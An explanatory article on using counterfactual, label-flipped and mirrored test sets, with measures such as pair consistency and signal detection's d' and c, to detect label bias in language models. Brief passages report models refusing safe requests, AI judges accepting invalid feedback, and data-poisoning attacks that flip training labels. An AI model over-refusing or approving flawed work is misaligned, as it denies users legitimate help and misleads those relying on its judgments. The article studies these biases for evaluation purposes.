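# Counterfactual and label-flipped test sets as a way to detect label bias in language models

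## Labels, evidence and altered test items

To build counterfactual and label-flipped test sets, researchers edit a number, a name or a date in an ordinary test question so that a different answer becomes correct. They then run the language model on both versions. A model that relies on the text of the question should change its answer to match the edit. If the model gives the old answer anyway, something other than the text produced that answer, and most research on these test sets tries to find out what.

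### The task and its labels

Most of the items belong to a task called natural language inference. Each item pairs evidence with a claim. The evidence, which researchers usually call the "premise", is a text or table that the model must take as given. The claim, or "hypothesis", is a sentence that the model must judge against that evidence. Each item also has a gold label, the answer the dataset's makers count as correct.

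Datasets usually have three labels. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives the criteria used for two large datasets: a claim is entailed if it is definitely true given the evidence, contradicted if it is definitely not true, and neutral if it might be true. Some datasets drop the neutral label. Among those built on tables, TabFact has two labels and InfoTabS has three (Gupta, Bhat and colleagues, 2021, *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?*).

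The example from here on is a small table about the 2003 film *Hulk*, taken from *Exploring the Numerical Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models* (Akhtar, Shankarampeta and colleagues, 2023).

| Hulk | |
|---|---|
| Running time | 138 minutes |
| Director | Ang Lee |
| Released | 20 June 2003 |
| Box office | $245.4 million |
| Budget | $137 million |

The table entails the claim "The movie has a length of 138 minutes" and contradicts a claim that the film lasts one hour. A claim that the crew shot it in San Francisco would be neutral, because no row covers the filming location. A two-label dataset has no label for such a claim.

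Gold labels are human decisions, and some are debatable. For example, Akhtar and colleagues label "about two hours" as entailed by 138 minutes and "about 150 minutes" as contradicted, although 138 is closer to 150 than to 120.

### Editing the claim, editing the table

A label-preserving edit changes the claim or the evidence but not the gold label, while a label-flipping edit changes the gold label too. Edits to the running time are enough to illustrate both.

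| Edit | Claim | Running time in the table | Gold label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The movie has a length of 138 minutes. | 138 minutes | Entailed |
| Label-preserving, in the claim | The movie has a length of 2 hours and 18 minutes. | 138 minutes | Entailed |
| Label-flipping, in the claim | The movie has a length of 95 minutes. | 138 minutes | Contradicted |
| Label-flipping, in the table | The movie has a length of 138 minutes. | 95 minutes | Contradicted |

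The last two rows have the same gold label but test a model in different ways. A model that learned the length of *Hulk* in training can reject the 95-minute claim without using the table. When the table itself is changed, relying on that fact leads to the wrong answer. The wording of the claim also stays the same, so a model that relies on wording alone will give the same answer as before.

A counterfactual table has replaced values, so it no longer matches the original or the real world. Its effect on the gold label depends on the claim. If the film's budget changes from $137 million to $124.5 million, the claim about 138 minutes is still entailed. Akhtar and colleagues also have a claim that the film made $108.4 million profit, which the original table entails (245.4 minus 137), and an altered version with $120.9 million, which it contradicts. With the new budget the profit is $120.9 million,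 so the two claims swap labels.

Editing the evidence also works when the evidence is prose. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) kept the claim that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original evidence, she walks the ox in a green field. They rewrote it so that the ox carries her through the Sahara, which changed the gold label from contradicted to entailed.

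### Label bias, and three things that look like it

Label bias is a model's tendency to give one label more often than the evidence warrants. A model that answers "entailed" to nearly everything gets the 138-minute claim right and the 95-minute claim wrong, and would do much the same with any other film.

Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, measure the tendency in two ways. Their bias score starts from the average probability $\hat p(y)$ that the model assigns to each label $y$. They compute this average separately for the items of each gold label and then average the results, so that a lopsided dataset cannot distort it. The score is the distance from an even split over the set of labels $Y$:

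$$\text{BiasScore} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{y \in Y}\left|\hat p(y) - \frac{1}{|Y|}\right|$$

The other measure, the relative standard deviation, is calculated from answers instead of probabilities. It is the spread of the accuracies for each gold label around the overall accuracy, divided by the overall accuracy.

The bias score and the relative standard deviation can disagree badly. A model that gives "entailed" a probability of 0.55 on every item of a balanced two-label test has a bias score of only 0.05. But it always answers "entailed", so it gets every entailed claim right and every contradicted claim wrong, and its relative standard deviation is 1. On a collection of 279 classification tasks, the Llama-2 models that Reif and Schwartz tested had relative standard deviations of 0.6 or more when the prompt contained two worked examples or none. Eight examples lowered this to about 0.4, and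 adding more barely reduced it further.

Newer models show the bias too. In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) gave 12 open-weight models entailment items with equal numbers of each gold label. The models had to answer 0 for neutral, 1 for entailment or 2 for contradiction. They strongly favoured 1, and the smaller base version of Llama 3.1 never answered 2. This preference may be for the digit and have little to do with entailment. Bhatt and Ivanova also found that a correction fitted to one prompt format kept most of its benefit under another in only about 10% of cases, so the bias seems to depend on the prompt as well as the model, and a figure from one set-up may not apply to another.

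Identifying which answer a model favours takes some care. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models questions about legal texts, first as a choice between options A and B and then as yes/no questions. Braun concludes from the English results that models lean towards the word "no", whether it expresses agreement or disagreement. The counts better fit a drift towards option B, which all five models show under both the plain yes/no wording and the "disagree" wording. For example, Llama-3.1-8B chose option A 2,915 times out of 3,394. If it had kept to those choices when asked "Do you disagree" that A holds, it would have answered "no" 2,915 times, but it did so only 1,390 times.

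Other faults can produce the same wrong answers as label bias.

In the test set of ADD-1, where the claims are made by adding or removing an adjective, 85.27% of the items have the same gold label, so a model can reach that accuracy by always giving that label. Giving it often is not evidence of label bias on this test set, because it is the correct answer for most items. But a model that learns this proportion will make errors if it reproduces it on a test set with a different one.

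A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the gold label in a dataset without being a reason for it, and an annotation artifact is a shortcut created by the way people wrote the items. The word "not" is the standard example, because people inventing a false claim often just negate something. A model that has learned this shortcut will correctly answer "contradicted" to "Hulk was not directed by Ang Lee", but it will give the same answer to "Hulk was not directed by Steven Spielberg", which the table entails. Unlike errors from plain label bias, these errors appear only in items that contain the cue.

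**Reliance on prior knowledge.** Prior knowledge is what a model absorbed in training rather than from the evidence it is given. If an altered table gives a film's length as 95 minutes and the model still accepts 138, it may be recalling the real film. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) isolates this effect by replacing the evidence with a random sentence, so that "entailed" is never correct. The models answered "entailed" more often when they also labelled the claim true on its own. Wang and Liu (2026) observe in *The Table Says Otherwise* that when a table is unaltered and its facts are familiar, it is unclear whether a model read the answer or recalled it.

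One wrong answer usually can't show which fault caused it. A model that accepts the 138-minute claim against the 95-minute table could be biased towards "entailed" or relying on memory. Testing the claim of 95 minutes against the original table helps to separate the two, because a biased model accepts that claim too, while a model that relies on memory rejects it. An artifact could also contribute (perhaps claims with exact figures were mostly true in the training data), and ruling that out requires claims with different wording.

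Two of these terms have other meanings elsewhere. "Label-flipped" here describes a test item whose content changed so that another answer became correct. In the attacks covered by *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), someone alters the labels of training data but not the data itself. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) and *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025), the swapped labels are on the worked examples in a prompt. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025) reports an effect different from the "label bias" discussed here, in which models acting as judges changed their ratings of a blog post according to which model's name was on it.

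### Models that see only the claim

Hiding the evidence is an easy way to measure how well a model can predict labels from shortcuts in the claims. Researchers train a claim-only (or hypothesis-only) model on a dataset's claims and gold labels, then compare its accuracy with that of always giving the most common label.

A model that sees only the claim should do no better than always guessing the most common label. The sentence "The movie has a length of 138 minutes" doesn't reveal whether an unseen table supports it. Yet Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, found that claim-only models clearly beat the most common label on six of ten datasets. On SNLI, which has more than half a million items and uses photo captions as evidence, their model reached 69.0%, against 34.3% for the most common label. Gururangan and colleagues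 got 67% on the same data with an off-the-shelf classifier that uses only words and word pairs.

Poliak and colleagues allow that some of this accuracy may come from knowledge of the world, which they find easier to defend than statistical quirks of the dataset. SNLI's quirks come from the habits of the paid workers who saw a photo caption and wrote one claim for each label. For a contradiction, they wrote "nobody" or said the people in the photo were sleeping. For an entailed claim, they replaced "dog" with "animal", and for a neutral one, they added a purpose that the photo could not show. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the top cues for contradiction.

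Having language models write the claims does not help much. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave three models the same instructions as the SNLI workers. Claim-only classifiers scored between 86% and 96% on the model-written claims, higher than on the human-written ones. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions.

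So a high claim-only score shows that a model could do well on the dataset while ignoring the evidence. Altered items can test whether a given model does ignore it. Srikanth and Rudinger picked SNLI items that simple models had got right, mostly ones whose label could be guessed from the claim alone, and rewrote the evidence so that the label changed. A model trained on full items, with their artifacts left in, got 76% to 90% of the edited items right for five of the six possible label changes, so it clearly used the evidence. It was less reliable when the label changed from neutral to entailed, getting only 42% right.

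A dataset can contain shortcuts even when a claim-only model scores low on it. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) demonstrates that some shortcuts appear only when claim and evidence are seen together. *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025) describes one based on word overlap, in which models tend to answer "entailed" when a claim repeats most of the words in the evidence, regardless of what those words mean together. A claim-only model can't detect this overlap because it doesn't see the evidence.

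### Why tables are convenient

Srikanth and Rudinger wrote their 600 altered items by hand, with one author editing and the other checking. Prose needs this care because changing one fact can make it inconsistent with the sentences around it. Tables are much easier to alter. A program can replace the number next to "Running time" and leave everything else unchanged. The claim about the film's length depends only on that cell, so comparing two numbers gives the new gold label. With three labels, a program can also delete the row, as Gupta and colleagues do, which makes the claim neutral. Akhtar and colleagues note that tables contain many numbers and are common in sources such as financial documents and scientific papers.

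Turning an entailed claim into a contradicted one is easy, because almost any other running time will do. Turning a contradicted claim into an entailed one is harder, because only 138 minutes fits the table and the editor has to find the right cell to get that value. Gupta and colleagues did all their edits of this kind by hand. Cells can also depend on one another. If the *Hulk* table had a row for profit, changing the budget would make the table inconsistent unless the profit was corrected too.

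## What a rise, a fall or no change in accuracy means

Suppose a researcher has 100 claims, each entailed by its own table, and makes a second version of each item by altering the claim or the table so that the table contradicts the claim. A model then labels all 200 items as either "entailed" or "contradicted". Four hypothetical models would score as follows.

| Model | Originals right (all entailed) | Altered items right (all contradicted) |
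|---|---|---|
| Good reader | 95 | 95 |
| Always answers "contradicted" | 0 | 100 |
| Always answers "entailed" | 100 | 0 |
| Coin-flipper | about 50 | about 50 |

High accuracy on both the original and the flipped test sets is evidence against label bias, because only a model that reads the inputs well can achieve it. A model may be biased if it gives the same answer after the flip. The correct answer changes in every pair, so such a model gets one version right and the other wrong.

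Now suppose 50 of the originals are entailed and 50 are contradicted, and all 100 are flipped. The good reader still scores 95 before and after the flip. The model that always answers "contradicted" gets the 50 contradicted originals right, then the other 50 right after the flip, so it scores 50 both times. The model that always answers "entailed" also scores 50 both times, so both models' totals look like the coin-flipper's. Splitting the results by the direction of the flip reveals the bias. The "contradicted" model goes from 0% to 100% on claims that were originally entailed, and from 100% to 0% on the rest.

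Flipping labels in both directions is still worthwhile because it separates label bias from prior knowledge. Suppose a model has learned the true length of every film and ignores altered tables. If all the original examples are entailed, its accuracy falls from 100% to 0% after the flip, just like that of a model that always answers "entailed". With flips in both directions, its accuracy falls sharply in each, while the label-biased model's accuracy falls in one and rises in the other.

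### The sum rule and the difference rule

Each pair has one of four outcomes. Let $R$ be the share of pairs that the model gets right both times and $W$ the share it gets wrong both times. Let $O$ be the share where it is right only on the original, and $N$ the share where it is right only on the new, altered version. The two accuracies are then

$$A_{\text{orig}} = R + O, \qquad A_{\text{flip}} = R + N$$

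The four shares add up to 1, so adding the accuracies gives

$$A_{\text{orig}} + A_{\text{flip}} = 2R + O + N = 1 + R - W$$

and subtracting them gives

$$A_{\text{flip}} - A_{\text{orig}} = N - O$$

With only two labels, a model that is right only on the original gave both versions the old label, and one that is right only on the altered version gave both the new label. The change in accuracy is therefore the share of pairs given the new label twice minus the share given the old label twice. When every flip goes from "entailed" to "contradicted", this difference measures the model's net lean towards "contradicted". It doesn't show how large either share is, since a fall of 20 points could mean that the model labelled 20% of pairs "entailed" twice and none "contradicted" twice, or 50% and 30%.

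A model that never changes its answer has $R = W = 0$, so its accuracies add up to exactly 1. The coin-flipper's accuracies also add up to 1 on average, because it gets a quarter of the pairs right both times and a quarter wrong both times. A model that follows a shortcut can match the coin-flipper on each accuracy as well. If it answers "entailed" to half the claims because of their wording and never looks at the table, it scores 50% on both test sets. The researcher can tell these two models apart only by comparing the two answers to each pair. The shortcut model gives the same answer both times for every pair, while the coin-flipper does so for about half of them.

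$R$ can't be larger than the lower of the two accuracies or smaller than their sum minus 1. For the good reader, $R$ must lie between 90% and 95%, so the paired answers add little information. For a model that scores 50% on both sets, $R$ could be anything from 0% to 50%.

With three labels the algebra still holds, but the result can't be interpreted the same way. A model that always answers "neutral" is wrong on both versions of a claim whose label changes from entailed to contradicted, so its accuracies add up to 0 even though it never changed its answer. On such datasets, directly counting how often the model keeps its answer is safer.

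### Reading a result

| Result | Possible explanations | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| High accuracy before and after | The model uses the evidence | Hide the evidence and test again |
| Same answer to both versions of most pairs | Label bias, a shortcut or prior knowledge | Split the pairs by direction |
| Accuracy rises after a one-way flip | A lean towards the new label, or easier altered items | Flip other items the opposite way |
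| Accuracy falls after a one-way flip | A lean towards the old label, prior knowledge, or harder or faulty altered items | Flip the opposite way; use unfamiliar facts |
| About 50% both times | Guessing, a shortcut, or a constant answer on two-way flips | Compare the paired answers |
| Accuracy well above chance without the evidence | Shortcuts in the claims, or prior knowledge | Edit the evidence and leave the claim alone |

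High accuracy on both versions is stronger evidence that a model uses the table if the researcher edited the table, because a model that relies only on the claim can't get both versions right. But when the researcher edits the claim, the wording can reveal the label. For example, if claims were made false by adding "not", a model that links "not" with "contradicted" gets every pair right without using the tables.

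Some models' accuracy rises after the flip on numerical claims about tables, but this could also happen without any label bias if the altered claims are easier than the originals. For example, if an editor changes a film's length from 138 minutes to 9,000 minutes, a model can reject the altered claim because no film is that long.

### Contrast sets and pair consistency

The share $R$ is the model's pair consistency. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) introduced this measure in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, where they define it for groups of any size and call it contrast consistency.

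They start from a picture of test items as points on a plane, with a winding line between the two labels. If a dataset happens to have no points near the bends, a straight line separates its labels well. The test set has the same gaps as the training set, so the straight line scores well there too. The remedy is to pick one test item and check the points around it. The local decision boundary around an item $x$ is the set of all items $x'$ within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of it, together with their correct labels $y'$:

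$$\{(x', y') \mid d(x, x') < \varepsilon\}$$

A contrast set is any sample from this neighbourhood, usually one whose labels differ from that of $x$. A model is consistent on the set only if it gets every item right, including the original.

Nobody has a good formula for the distance $d$ between two sentences, so Gardner and colleagues had experts judge it, usually the people who had built the dataset. They listed the abilities that the dataset should test, then changed items from its test set to test those abilities. For DROP, which asks for arithmetic and comparisons over a paragraph, they added reasoning steps to questions, turned "shortest" into "longest" and swapped the dates of events. They kept models out of the process because edits chosen to defeat one model are of little use for testing others. Most edits took one to three minutes, which adds up to 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 items.

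Researchers edited test examples from ten datasets and tested a strong model of the time on each. BERT, an early language model, correctly judged 93.8% of the original film reviews as positive or negative, but only 84.2% of the edited ones. Its consistency, the share of pairs in which it got both versions right, was 77.8%. On NLVR2, where the model checks a sentence against two photographs, accuracy fell from 76.4% to 61.1% and consistency was only 30.1%. The two consistency figures are not directly comparable, because NLVR2 groups have about three items on average, and random guessing gets 25% of pairs entirely right but only 12.5% of groups of three.

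Gardner and colleagues also tested whether a program could tell which word a phrase belongs to. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase that starts with "with" belongs to "talks". In "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". The program attached the phrase correctly in 64.7% of the originals and 46.0% of the altered sentences, and it was right both times in 17.3% of pairs. The accuracies add up to 1.107, so by the sum rule it was wrong both times in about 6.6% of pairs. In the remaining 76% it was right exactly once. Since there are only two sensible attachments, this means it gave the same answer to both sentences in most pairs. Gardner and colleagues also conclude that the program had a fixed preference for one word or the other and hardly used what followed "with".

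Harder or badly edited items could lower a model's score too. Gardner and colleagues tested themselves on four of the datasets, with each person judging items that someone else had edited. Their accuracy fell only slightly on the film reviews, from 94.3% to 93.9%. On Quoref, which tests whom or what a phrase refers to, it fell from 95.2% to 88.4%, so some of the model's loss there may come from the items. They also warn that low consistency on a contrast set reveals a failure, but high consistency doesn't rule one out, because the set covers only the few nearby items that someone thought of writing.

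### Separating sensitivity from response bias

A model can do badly on altered items because it can't tell entailed claims from contradicted ones, or because it can but still favours one answer. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate these two causes.

We can treat the model as if it gave every claim an internal score for how well the table supports it. Entailed claims score higher on average than non-entailed ones, but the two groups' scores overlap. The model answers "entailed" whenever the score passes a cut-off, called the criterion. Sensitivity is the distance between the two groups' average scores, and response bias is how far the criterion lies from the midpoint between those averages.

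Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas. Let $H$, the hit rate, be the share of entailed claims that the model calls "entailed", and let $F$, the false-alarm rate, be the share of contradicted claims that it calls "entailed". Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

The function $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. A $d'$ of 0 means the model can't distinguish the two kinds of claim. The model leans towards "entailed" if $c$ is negative and towards "contradicted" if $c$ is positive.

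When every label flips from entailed to contradicted, $H$ is the original accuracy and $F$ is 1 minus the accuracy after the flip. Stanislaw and Todorov's worked example has $H = 0.9332$ and $F = 0.3085$. The $z$ values are 1.5 and −0.5, so $d' = 2$ and $c = -0.5$. A model with these values would fall from 93% to 69% on an altered test set. With its criterion at the midpoint, it would score 84% both times. With its criterion equally far on the other side of the midpoint, its accuracy would rise from 69% to 93%. All three versions have a $d'$ of 2, so a fall, a rise and no change can come from models that distinguish true from false claims equally well.

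The formulas fail when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because $z$ is then infinite. One fix, the log-linear correction, adds 0.5 to each count of "entailed" answers and 1 to the corresponding number of items. With this correction, the four invented models have the following results.

| Model | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Good reader | 3.2 | 0 |
| Always answers "contradicted" | 0 | 2.6 |
| Always answers "entailed" | 0 | −2.6 |
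| Coin-flipper | 0 | 0 |

The shortcut model that scored 50% on both test sets would also get 0 on both measures. The measures use only the two accuracies, so they can't replace a comparison of the paired answers.

*Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested models on checking citations, and its figures show how much the separation can matter. The recall (hit rate) figures are for its harder cases, and $d'$ and $c$ are calculated from the two rates.

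| Model | Recall | False-positive rate | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.6% | 50.8% | 0.81 | −0.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.0% | 5.4% | 1.71 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 11.9% | 2.12 | 0.12 |

GPT-4o has much higher recall than Claude Opus 4.6, but it also gave the positive answer in half of the cases where that was wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 discriminates better, with a $d'$ more than twice as large, and gives the positive answer much less readily.

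$d'$ is free of response bias only if the scores of both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, and a single pair of rates isn't enough to test this. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three small open-weight models on trivia questions and found unequal spreads in all 42 conditions. The scores were the probabilities the models gave to their own answers, so the result may not carry over to judging claims against tables. Still, small differences in $d'$ between models with very different criteria are somewhat suspect.

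If a model also rates its confidence, researchers can avoid the assumption by using a measure called AUC. In a test with entailed and contradicted claims, AUC is the chance that a random entailed claim gets a higher score than a random contradicted one, and guessing gives 0.5. In a pilot test described in *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), four commercial models judged whether people or AI had written short German chat messages. None of them called more than 16% of the AI messages "AI". But the confidence ratings of Claude Opus 4.6 gave AUCs between 0.69 and 0.90, depending on the prompt, so it ranked the messages fairly well but set its criterion much too far towards "human". GPT-5.4-mini had AUCs between 0.20 and 0.34, so it tended to rate human messages as more AI-like than the AI ones, which changing the criterion can't fix.

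The same formulas work for other yes-or-no behaviour, such as refusing requests. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) counts refusing an unsafe request as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm. It finds that system prompts affect a model's overall tendency to refuse more than its ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones.

### Spread across labels

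The relative standard deviation that Reif and Schwartz use needs no theory of internal scores. With $A_y$ for the accuracy on items with gold label $y$, and $A$ for the overall accuracy, it is

$$\text{RSD} = \frac{1}{A}\sqrt{\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y \in Y}(A_y - A)^2}$$

For a one-way flip with two labels, this measure equals the gap between the two accuracies divided by their sum. A model that always gives the same answer scores 1, while the accurate model and the one that guesses at random both score 0. The model whose accuracy fell from 93% to 69% scores 0.15.

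Bhatt and Ivanova compare how often a model gives each label with how often that label is correct. They add up the differences and halve the total. For a one-way flip, the result is half the gap between the accuracies. On two-way flips, both this measure and the accuracy gap still detect a model that always gives the same answer, provided the researcher groups items by gold label and not by version. Neither measure can distinguish label bias from prior knowledge on a one-way flip, because a model that recalls the original facts produces the same gap.

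Accuracy can become more even across labels while other signs of bias get worse. Reif and Schwartz found that training Llama-2 models to follow instructions lowered the relative standard deviation of their accuracy across labels but often raised their bias score, which measures how far their average probabilities are from an even split.

### Label bias in recent models

Models can lean toward different labels on the same items. *DeepSciVerify* (Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues, 2026) gave models 565 scientific claims, each with the abstract of a cited paper, and asked whether the abstract supported the claim, contradicted it or had too little information. GPT-5.4 was cautious, answering "not enough information" for 33% of the supported claims, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled 34% of the claims with too little information as supported. The older GPT-4 had the most even accuracy, with 81% on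 supported claims, 86% on contradicted claims and 74% on claims with too little information. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 81%, 90% and 56%. Dividing the standard deviation of each model's three accuracies by their plain average gives a relative standard deviation of 0.06 for GPT-4 and 0.19 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The 90% on contradicted claims may slightly overstate the model's ability, because GPT-3.5 wrote those claims by negating real sentences, which could leave a cue in the wording.

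Overall accuracy can hide a model's bias against a rare label. In *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026), another test on scientific claims, Qwen3 found 80% of the contradicted claims, Llama 3.1 39% and Mistral 27%. Only 7.5% of the items were contradicted, so the 53-point gap between Qwen3 and Mistral changes overall accuracy by just 4 points. A smaller model trained for entailment found 89% of the contradicted claims, but largely because it used that label too often. Only 15% of the claims it called contradicted really were.

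Models that grade other systems' work tend to be biased towards approval. The judges in *Beyond Consensus* (2025) checked feedback on 366 faulty programs written by high-school students. They accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but identified less than 25% of the invalid feedback. On a test with only valid feedback, their accuracy would have been above 96% despite this bias.

How much a bias lowers accuracy varies a lot. To estimate the loss, Bhatt and Ivanova remove the bias and measure accuracy again. They take 100 items with balanced labels, average the log-probability that the model gives to each option, and subtract that average from the option's score on all the other items. On bAbI, a set of yes/no questions about very short stories, the small base version of Llama 3.1 got 59.0% right and gave the same answer to about 91% of the questions. The correction raised its accuracy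 by 28.9 points, to within a point of the instruction-trained version, which gained only 2.1 points from its own correction. So nearly all of the gap between the two had come from response bias. On SNLI, the same correction removed two thirds of the base model's bias but raised its accuracy by only 5.4 points, to about 54%, so most of its errors there had some other cause.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, uses almost the same arithmetic on questions that have no correct answer. Ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families said whether they approved of a course of action in a moral dilemma, and separately whether they opposed it. Let $p_+$ be the probability that a model endorses the action when "yes" endorses it, and $p_-$ the probability when "no" does. Then

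$$\text{stance} = p_+ + p_- - 1, \qquad \text{pull of "yes"} = p_+ - p_-$$

These are the same sum and difference as before, but calculated from whether the model endorses the action instead of whether it is right. With reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a pull of −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1, a very strong lean towards "no". Huang reversed the order of the options to split this into −0.70 for the word itself and −0.21 for a preference for the option printed last. With reasoning switched on, the pull shrank by 0.70.

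However, a difference near zero doesn't show that a model is unbiased. GPT-5.6-Luna had a pull of only −0.08, but when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral letters and varied their meaning and order, the model preferred the affirmative verdict by 0.42, whichever letter stood for it. Yes/no questions can't isolate such a preference because the word and the verdict always go together. Entailment tests have the same weakness if "entailed" is always option 1. Swapping the digits would show whether the models Bhatt and Ivanova tested prefer the digit or the judgement.

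Easy items can also hide label bias. In Huang's data, the bias nearly vanished on dilemmas where a model strongly favoured one option and was largest where it was almost undecided. Signal detection theory predicts the same pattern for altered claims. If a model's criterion is shifted half a standard deviation towards "entailed" and its $d'$ is 1, its accuracy falls from 84% to 50% after the flip. On easier claims, where its $d'$ is 6, the same shift only lowers accuracy from nearly 100% to 99%.

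## Mirrored test sets for arguments and for factual claims

A mirrored test set keeps every original item and adds a flipped partner, so that a cue in the wording appears equally often with each answer. A model that follows the cue gets one item in each pair right and the other wrong, scoring 50%. Two studies from 2019 built such sets, one for everyday arguments and one for fact-checking. The models they tested are long out of date, but the method works for any model.

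### Choosing the missing step in an argument

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, used a dataset from *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* by Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2018). Each item has a claim, a reason for it and two candidate warrants. A warrant is an assumption, usually unstated, that makes the reason support the claim. In "It's raining, so take an umbrella", the warrant is that getting wet is bad. The other candidate in each item, called the alternative warrant, makes the same reason support the opposite claim.

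| Part | Example (lightly reworded) |
|---|---|
| Reason | Nobody has to use Google |
| Claim | Google is not a harmful monopoly |
| Warrant (correct) | Other search engines do not lead back to Google |
| Alternative warrant (wrong) | All other search engines lead back to Google |

If other search engines work independently, people really can avoid Google, and the claim follows. If they all lead back to Google, the choice isn't a real one, and the reason becomes part of a case against the company. Writing $R$ for the reason, $W$ for the warrant, $A$ for the alternative and $C$ for the claim:

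$$R \wedge W \rightarrow C, \qquad R \wedge A \rightarrow \neg C$$

The model chooses between two sentences, called warrants, instead of labelling a single claim. The warrants come in random order, so always picking the first one does no better than chance. But a model can do better by favouring a certain kind of warrant, and the way the dataset was made allowed this in several ways.

Habernal and colleagues took their arguments from reader comments on the New York Times debate pages. Paid workers first wrote the alternative warrant by working out how the reason could support the opposite claim. They then changed it as little as possible to get the correct warrant. This produced 1,970 items, with 1,210 for training, 316 for development and 444 for testing.

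In *Reproduction and Revival of the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task*, Rodrigues, Branco and colleagues (2020) trace the dataset's best-known cue, the word "not", to the fact that inserting it is the easiest way to reverse a sentence. The correct warrant was usually the edited one, so "not" appears there more often. Habernal and colleagues used a related cue as a baseline. They had a simple language model pick the less fluent warrant, because they expected edited sentences to read slightly worse. It got 61.7% of the development items right, but only 50.0% of the test items.

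### Productivity and coverage

Niven and Kao describe each cue with two numbers. A cue $k$, such as the word "not", applies to an item if it appears in one warrant but not in the other. Suppose it applies to $\alpha_k$ of the $n$ items, and the warrant containing it is correct in $r_k$ of those. Its coverage $\xi_k$ and productivity $\pi_k$ are

$$\xi_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{n}, \qquad \pi_k = \frac{r_k}{\alpha_k}$$

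Coverage measures how often a model could use the cue, and productivity how often the cue is right. With two options, a productivity of 50% makes a cue worthless. A model that picks the warrant with the cue whenever it applies, and otherwise guesses, has an expected accuracy of

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \xi_k\left(\pi_k - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The last column below applies this formula to Niven and Kao's figures for "not".

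| Items | Productivity of "not" | Coverage of "not" | Accuracy of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 65% | 66% | 60% |
| Development | 62% | 44% | 55% |
| Test | 52% | 77% | 52% |
| All | 61% | 64% | 57% |

The word "not" predicts the correct answer well in the training data but barely predicts it in the test data, so it can't explain a high test score by itself. Niven and Kao also found weaker cues in common words such as "is", "do" and "are", and predictive ones in phrases such as "will not" and "cannot". A model that combines many of these cues can do better than any single rule.

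### BERT without the argument

Niven and Kao trained the large version of BERT 20 times from different random starting points. The best run got 77.0% of the test items right, close to the human score of 79.8%, but the median was 71.2%, and five runs hardly learned anything. Niven and Kao describe the human score as the average for untrained people, but Habernal and colleagues report it as the mean for all 173 participants in their survey, including some with training. Participants with extensive training in reasoning averaged 90.9%.

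To find out where the accuracy came from, Niven and Kao trained BERT again with parts of each item missing.

| What BERT saw | Best run | Median run |
|---|---|---|
| Claim, reason and warrants | 77.0% | 71.2% |
| Warrants only | 71.2% | 67.5% |
| Reason and warrants | 75.0% | 57.4% |
| Claim and warrants | 73.2% | 50.3% |

BERT still reached 71% when given only the warrants, with no argument to complete. The obvious explanation is cues in the wording. Prior knowledge could also contribute, since a model might pick the warrant that is true in the real world, for example that other search engines don't all redirect to Google.

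Niven and Kao explain the remaining six points by adding two gains. Including the reason raised the best score by about four points and including the claim raised it by two, which brings the total to 77%. This explanation isn't very convincing, because gains from separate best runs need not add up, and the median scores fell when BERT saw more of the item. And as with claim-only models, a high score without the argument doesn't show that the model trained on full items ignored it.

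### Negating the claim

The mirrored test set addresses this problem by negating the claim and keeping the reason the same. The alternative warrant supports the opposite claim, so it becomes the correct answer.

| Version | Claim | Correct warrant | Wrong warrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Google is not a harmful monopoly | Other search engines do not lead back to Google | All other search engines lead back to Google |
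| Mirrored partner | Google is a harmful monopoly | All other search engines lead back to Google | Other search engines do not lead back to Google |

Niven and Kao put both the original and mirrored versions in the test set, which doubled it to 888 items. This required few new claims, because Habernal and colleagues had already prepared two opposing claims for each debate. A native English speaker negated the claims that lacked an existing opposite.

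A model that doesn't use the claim gets the same reason and the same two warrants in both versions, so it picks the same warrant each time. By the sum rule, its accuracies on the two halves then add up to 1. This holds whether it picks the warrant because it contains the word "not", because it is fluent or because it is true.

On this set, BERT's mean accuracy was 50.4% and its best run reached 53.3%. Even the best run isn't evidence of ability, because the best of 20 random guessers on an 888-item test would also be expected to score about 53%.

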